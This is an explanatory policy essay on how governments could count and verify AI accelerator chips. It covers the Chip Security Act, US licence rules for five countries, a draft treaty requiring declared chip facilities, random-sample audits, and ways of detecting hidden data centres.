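The Chip Security Act, a US bill that had not become law by early December 2026, would make some check of this kind compulsory for exported accelerators. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March. In June its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, filed an amendment that would begin with an official assessment of possible mechanisms (Huizenga 2026). In July the bill was due to be included in an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website.

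In mid-November, negotiators were still working on the defence bill and expected to release the final text in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a set of bills restricting chip sales to China to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

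The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The department would choose the mechanism. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic on-site audits or inventories, certification by an American company that it still controls the chips, location checks by landmark servers, and other methods the department approves.

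These options would give very different assurance. An inventory is an item count, a location check covers only chips that are online, and a certificate is the holder's own declaration. The requirement would not cover chips sold abroad before it took effect, as long as they stayed with the same owner in the same country.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips or set out replicas beforehand, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. The Commerce Department could still order surprise visits, since a periodic inspection doesn't have to follow a published schedule.

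The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster's account is weak evidence because he supports the bill and the conversation was private, but Nvidia's own development work suggests that some form of the check is feasible.

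Critics also fear that the checks would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the added location functions to compromise systems that depend on the chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill forbids kill switches. However, the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The clause also doesn't resolve the critics' main concern, because any new function that answers outside messages gives attackers something more to probe.

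### Licences for five more countries

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary judged the risk of diversion there "higher-than-normal". According to Morrison Foerster, the rule exempts sales to users with American headquarters or an American parent company if the exporter reports them.

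The rule also requires a licence for chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings.

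These measures control flows of chips. BIS learns from a licence application who wants how many chips, and it can stop a shipment by refusing the licence. But none of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists obliges an owner in Malaysia to declare the accelerators it already has. The rule does affect the use of some existing chips, because data centres already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An owner who secretly sends chips to China is unlikely to apply, and BIS has no inventory that would reveal the loss.

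In safeguards terms, the rule improves the record of increases (X) but does not establish the beginning inventory (PB). Even if BIS recorded every later sale perfectly, it could not calculate how many accelerators should be in Malaysia.

### A treaty that would gather the chips together

The most ambitious proposal would count existing accelerators before controlling new ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers such AI a threat to human survival. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

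The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. To enforce these limits, governments would have to put every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility open to inspection. A covered chip cluster is any set of chips that has more computing power or memory than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and is in one place, joined by fast links or working together. The 16-H100 threshold comes from the training limits. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

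A state would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available and the links between them. The state would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A new international technical body would have to approve each transfer, and inspectors could watch it.

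To close the scrap loophole, the draft counts a broken or surplus chip as a working one until officials have supervised its destruction and issued a certificate. A cloud company that wrote off 8,000 accelerators would still have to account for all of them until their destruction was certified. Owners could not sell salvaged parts without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips cheaply, giving owners a reason to hand them over instead of selling them to a repair shop.

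Governments would find the chips already in circulation by requiring owners to report them and comparing the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. They could also interview data-centre technicians, pay owners to come forward and use the police against those who did not. Large data centres could keep operating where they are, under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

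The treaty text and its implementation plan give different timetables for this. The text allows 120 days for all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Under the plan, authorities would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years for the rest. The plan's timetable is more believable because the smallest clusters are the most numerous and the easiest to hide.

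Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth searching for even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world stock. If 10,000 hidden accelerators are enough for a banned training run, they remain enough no matter how many more chips companies build. The argument is sound for a halt, but weaker for a policy concerned with each country's share of the stock.

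Better training methods would make the limit of 16 less effective. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so an equivalent limit would be about five H100s after one year and about two after the second. They therefore also propose banning some research into AI methods, so that inspectors do not eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Such a ban would be far more intrusive than counting chips, but without it the count would soon become ineffective.

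The draft provides for monitoring new chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they are installed in a declared facility. The monitoring covers high-bandwidth memory as well as logic dies. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If China joined, the count would include SMIC's production, which no register of American exports could cover.

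The new technical body would coordinate the inspections, and the United States and China would also verify each other's compliance independently. An Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, would approve challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspicious site on demand. The council would make proactive decisions by consensus, which appears to let either country block an inspection of its own sites, although a refusal would arouse suspicion.

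### Following a random sample

A lighter method would leave the chips where they are and audit only some of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors check the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. The inspecting government or international body, called the Verifier, would look for diversions large enough to make thousands of chips available for several months, and could exempt small owners. Inspectors would visit the chips, supported by cameras and identifiers that are hard to forge.

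As with a count at Megaspeed, the sample would have to come from the makers' list, because an owner's list omits any chips the owner is hiding. If factories had made 10 million accelerators and somebody had diverted 5,000, inspectors would need to check 5,990 chips at random for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one diverted chip. Three inspectors, each checking ten chips a day, could do this in a year, not counting travel.

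Honest errors in the records would make the result harder to interpret. The 5,990 checks would include about three diverted chips on average. If records were faulty for 1 percent of the chips that had not been diverted, because of a bankrupt reseller or an unrecorded repair, another 60 or so would appear to be missing. In 2010, 19 percent of the recent transfers in the American source register were overdue, so 1 percent may be too low. The inspectors would have to trace all 63 or so to find the three diverted ones, which they could do because each chip has a number and a last known holder.

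Chips already in use would produce most of the errors. Baker and colleagues call them "a challenge", but think inspectors could retroactively verify the locations and owners of many. An auditor would have to trace these chips forward from their first sale, and might reach a reseller that kept no records. The sample would also miss accelerators from any factory that withheld its list.

### Finding sites that nobody has declared

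The draft treaty and the sampling method both need a way to find chips that are not on any list. Accelerators leave no residue like the uranium particles that can expose a secret enrichment plant, but they use power and give off heat while running. An H100 draws about 700 watts. Scher and colleagues rate how well different detection methods would work for clusters of various sizes.

| Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | Power of the chips alone | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Methods rated very useful for international inspectors |
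|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Satellite images, electricity records, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | The same, plus monitoring of the black market |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
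| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

Electricity is a good indicator of the largest sites, which need substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph. But it is much less specific evidence than a particle of enriched uranium, because it does not show what the power is for. An aluminium smelter can draw as much as a data centre, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit smelters to check that nobody has converted one. Electricity records are of little use for sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 draws no more than an ordinary factory, and one with 16 draws about as much as a home electric car charger.

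Satellite images can reveal slightly smaller sites, and Scher and colleagues rate them somewhat useful for sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents. That estimate is for intelligence agencies, and researchers using public images do much worse. Epoch AI expects to miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which is about 124,000 H100-equivalents at the computing capacity per megawatt of OpenAI's Abilene expansion. Baker and colleagues say satellites would struggle to find a data centre that was under water or well disguised. Electricity use and heat reveal nothing about a site once its owner has switched it off.

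Power measurements can also reveal hidden work inside a declared data centre, a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors would attach power meters and other sensors to the servers, estimate how much computation the chips performed, and compare it with the jobs the operator declared. This resembles the material balance at a reprocessing plant, because chips can be counted as items but their computation has to be measured. If the measurement error at a site with 100,000 chips had a standard deviation of 2 percent, or 2,000 chips' worth of work, the smallest detectable amount of undeclared work would be 3.29 × 2,000, or about 6,600 chips' worth.

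People are the best source of information about small sites. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to the AI model GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose giving employees confidential access to some of their employer's declarations, and regular meetings with inspectors, so that they could notice and report a false declaration.

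Secrecy becomes harder as a project grows. If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, and they acted independently, a secret project of 300 people would have a 95 percent chance of exposure, compared with 18 percent for a project of 20. A government could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and watching them, and automation will reduce the number of people such a project needs.

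The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, on 20 May 2026. WTFVote lists the bill as still awaiting action in the House.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers without the other state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. The smallest site these agencies could find depends on luck and the target's security, so nobody can give a detection limit in chips. Baker and colleagues consider intelligence and whistleblowers ready to use but of uncertain reliability.

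### Few makers, many owners

Supporters of counting chips argue that computing power is easier to control than anything else AI developers need. Large clusters are detectable because they occupy big buildings and use a great deal of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and a few companies control production. Scher and colleagues note that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Baker and colleagues conclude that inspectors could account for chips with less intrusion into other activities than they would need to account for data or algorithms, which fit on a storage drive.

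These arguments are strongest for new chips and large clusters. They all weaken once the chips are sold to thousands of owners. Developers are also getting better at training a single model across many small sites, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge would make inspections for hidden clusters less effective. A count that covered very small clusters would have to include gaming hardware, because 100 high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s.

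The need for secrecy is a further obstacle. A register would show rivals how much capacity a company has and whom a supplier sells to. A foreign government could also use a list of data centres to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues consider chip ownership much less sensitive than what the chips are used for, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. A register could stay confidential, as states' reports to the IAEA do, and a foundry could publish a fingerprint of its chip list without revealing the list.

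The objection that nobody has the power to demand the information is harder to answer. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools and judged how feasible each counterpart would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. One tool is the physical inventory listing, the itemised list of nuclear material that a facility must submit. Its counterpart would be a hardware inventory report listing a data centre's chips, processors, memory, network equipment and cooling systems.

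Krawec rates mandatory reporting by companies low in feasibility because no central authority has the power to compel it, not because chips are hard to list. A public database of news, research papers and shipping data rates high, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI companies falls in between. These ratings are one researcher's judgement of what could happen soon.

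A national government could fill part of that gap, as the United States did when Congress made the register of radioactive sources mandatory. But Avellar and Grunewald say BIS is short of money and uses outdated technology, and that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall. More money would also not give BIS officers the right to enter data centres in China.
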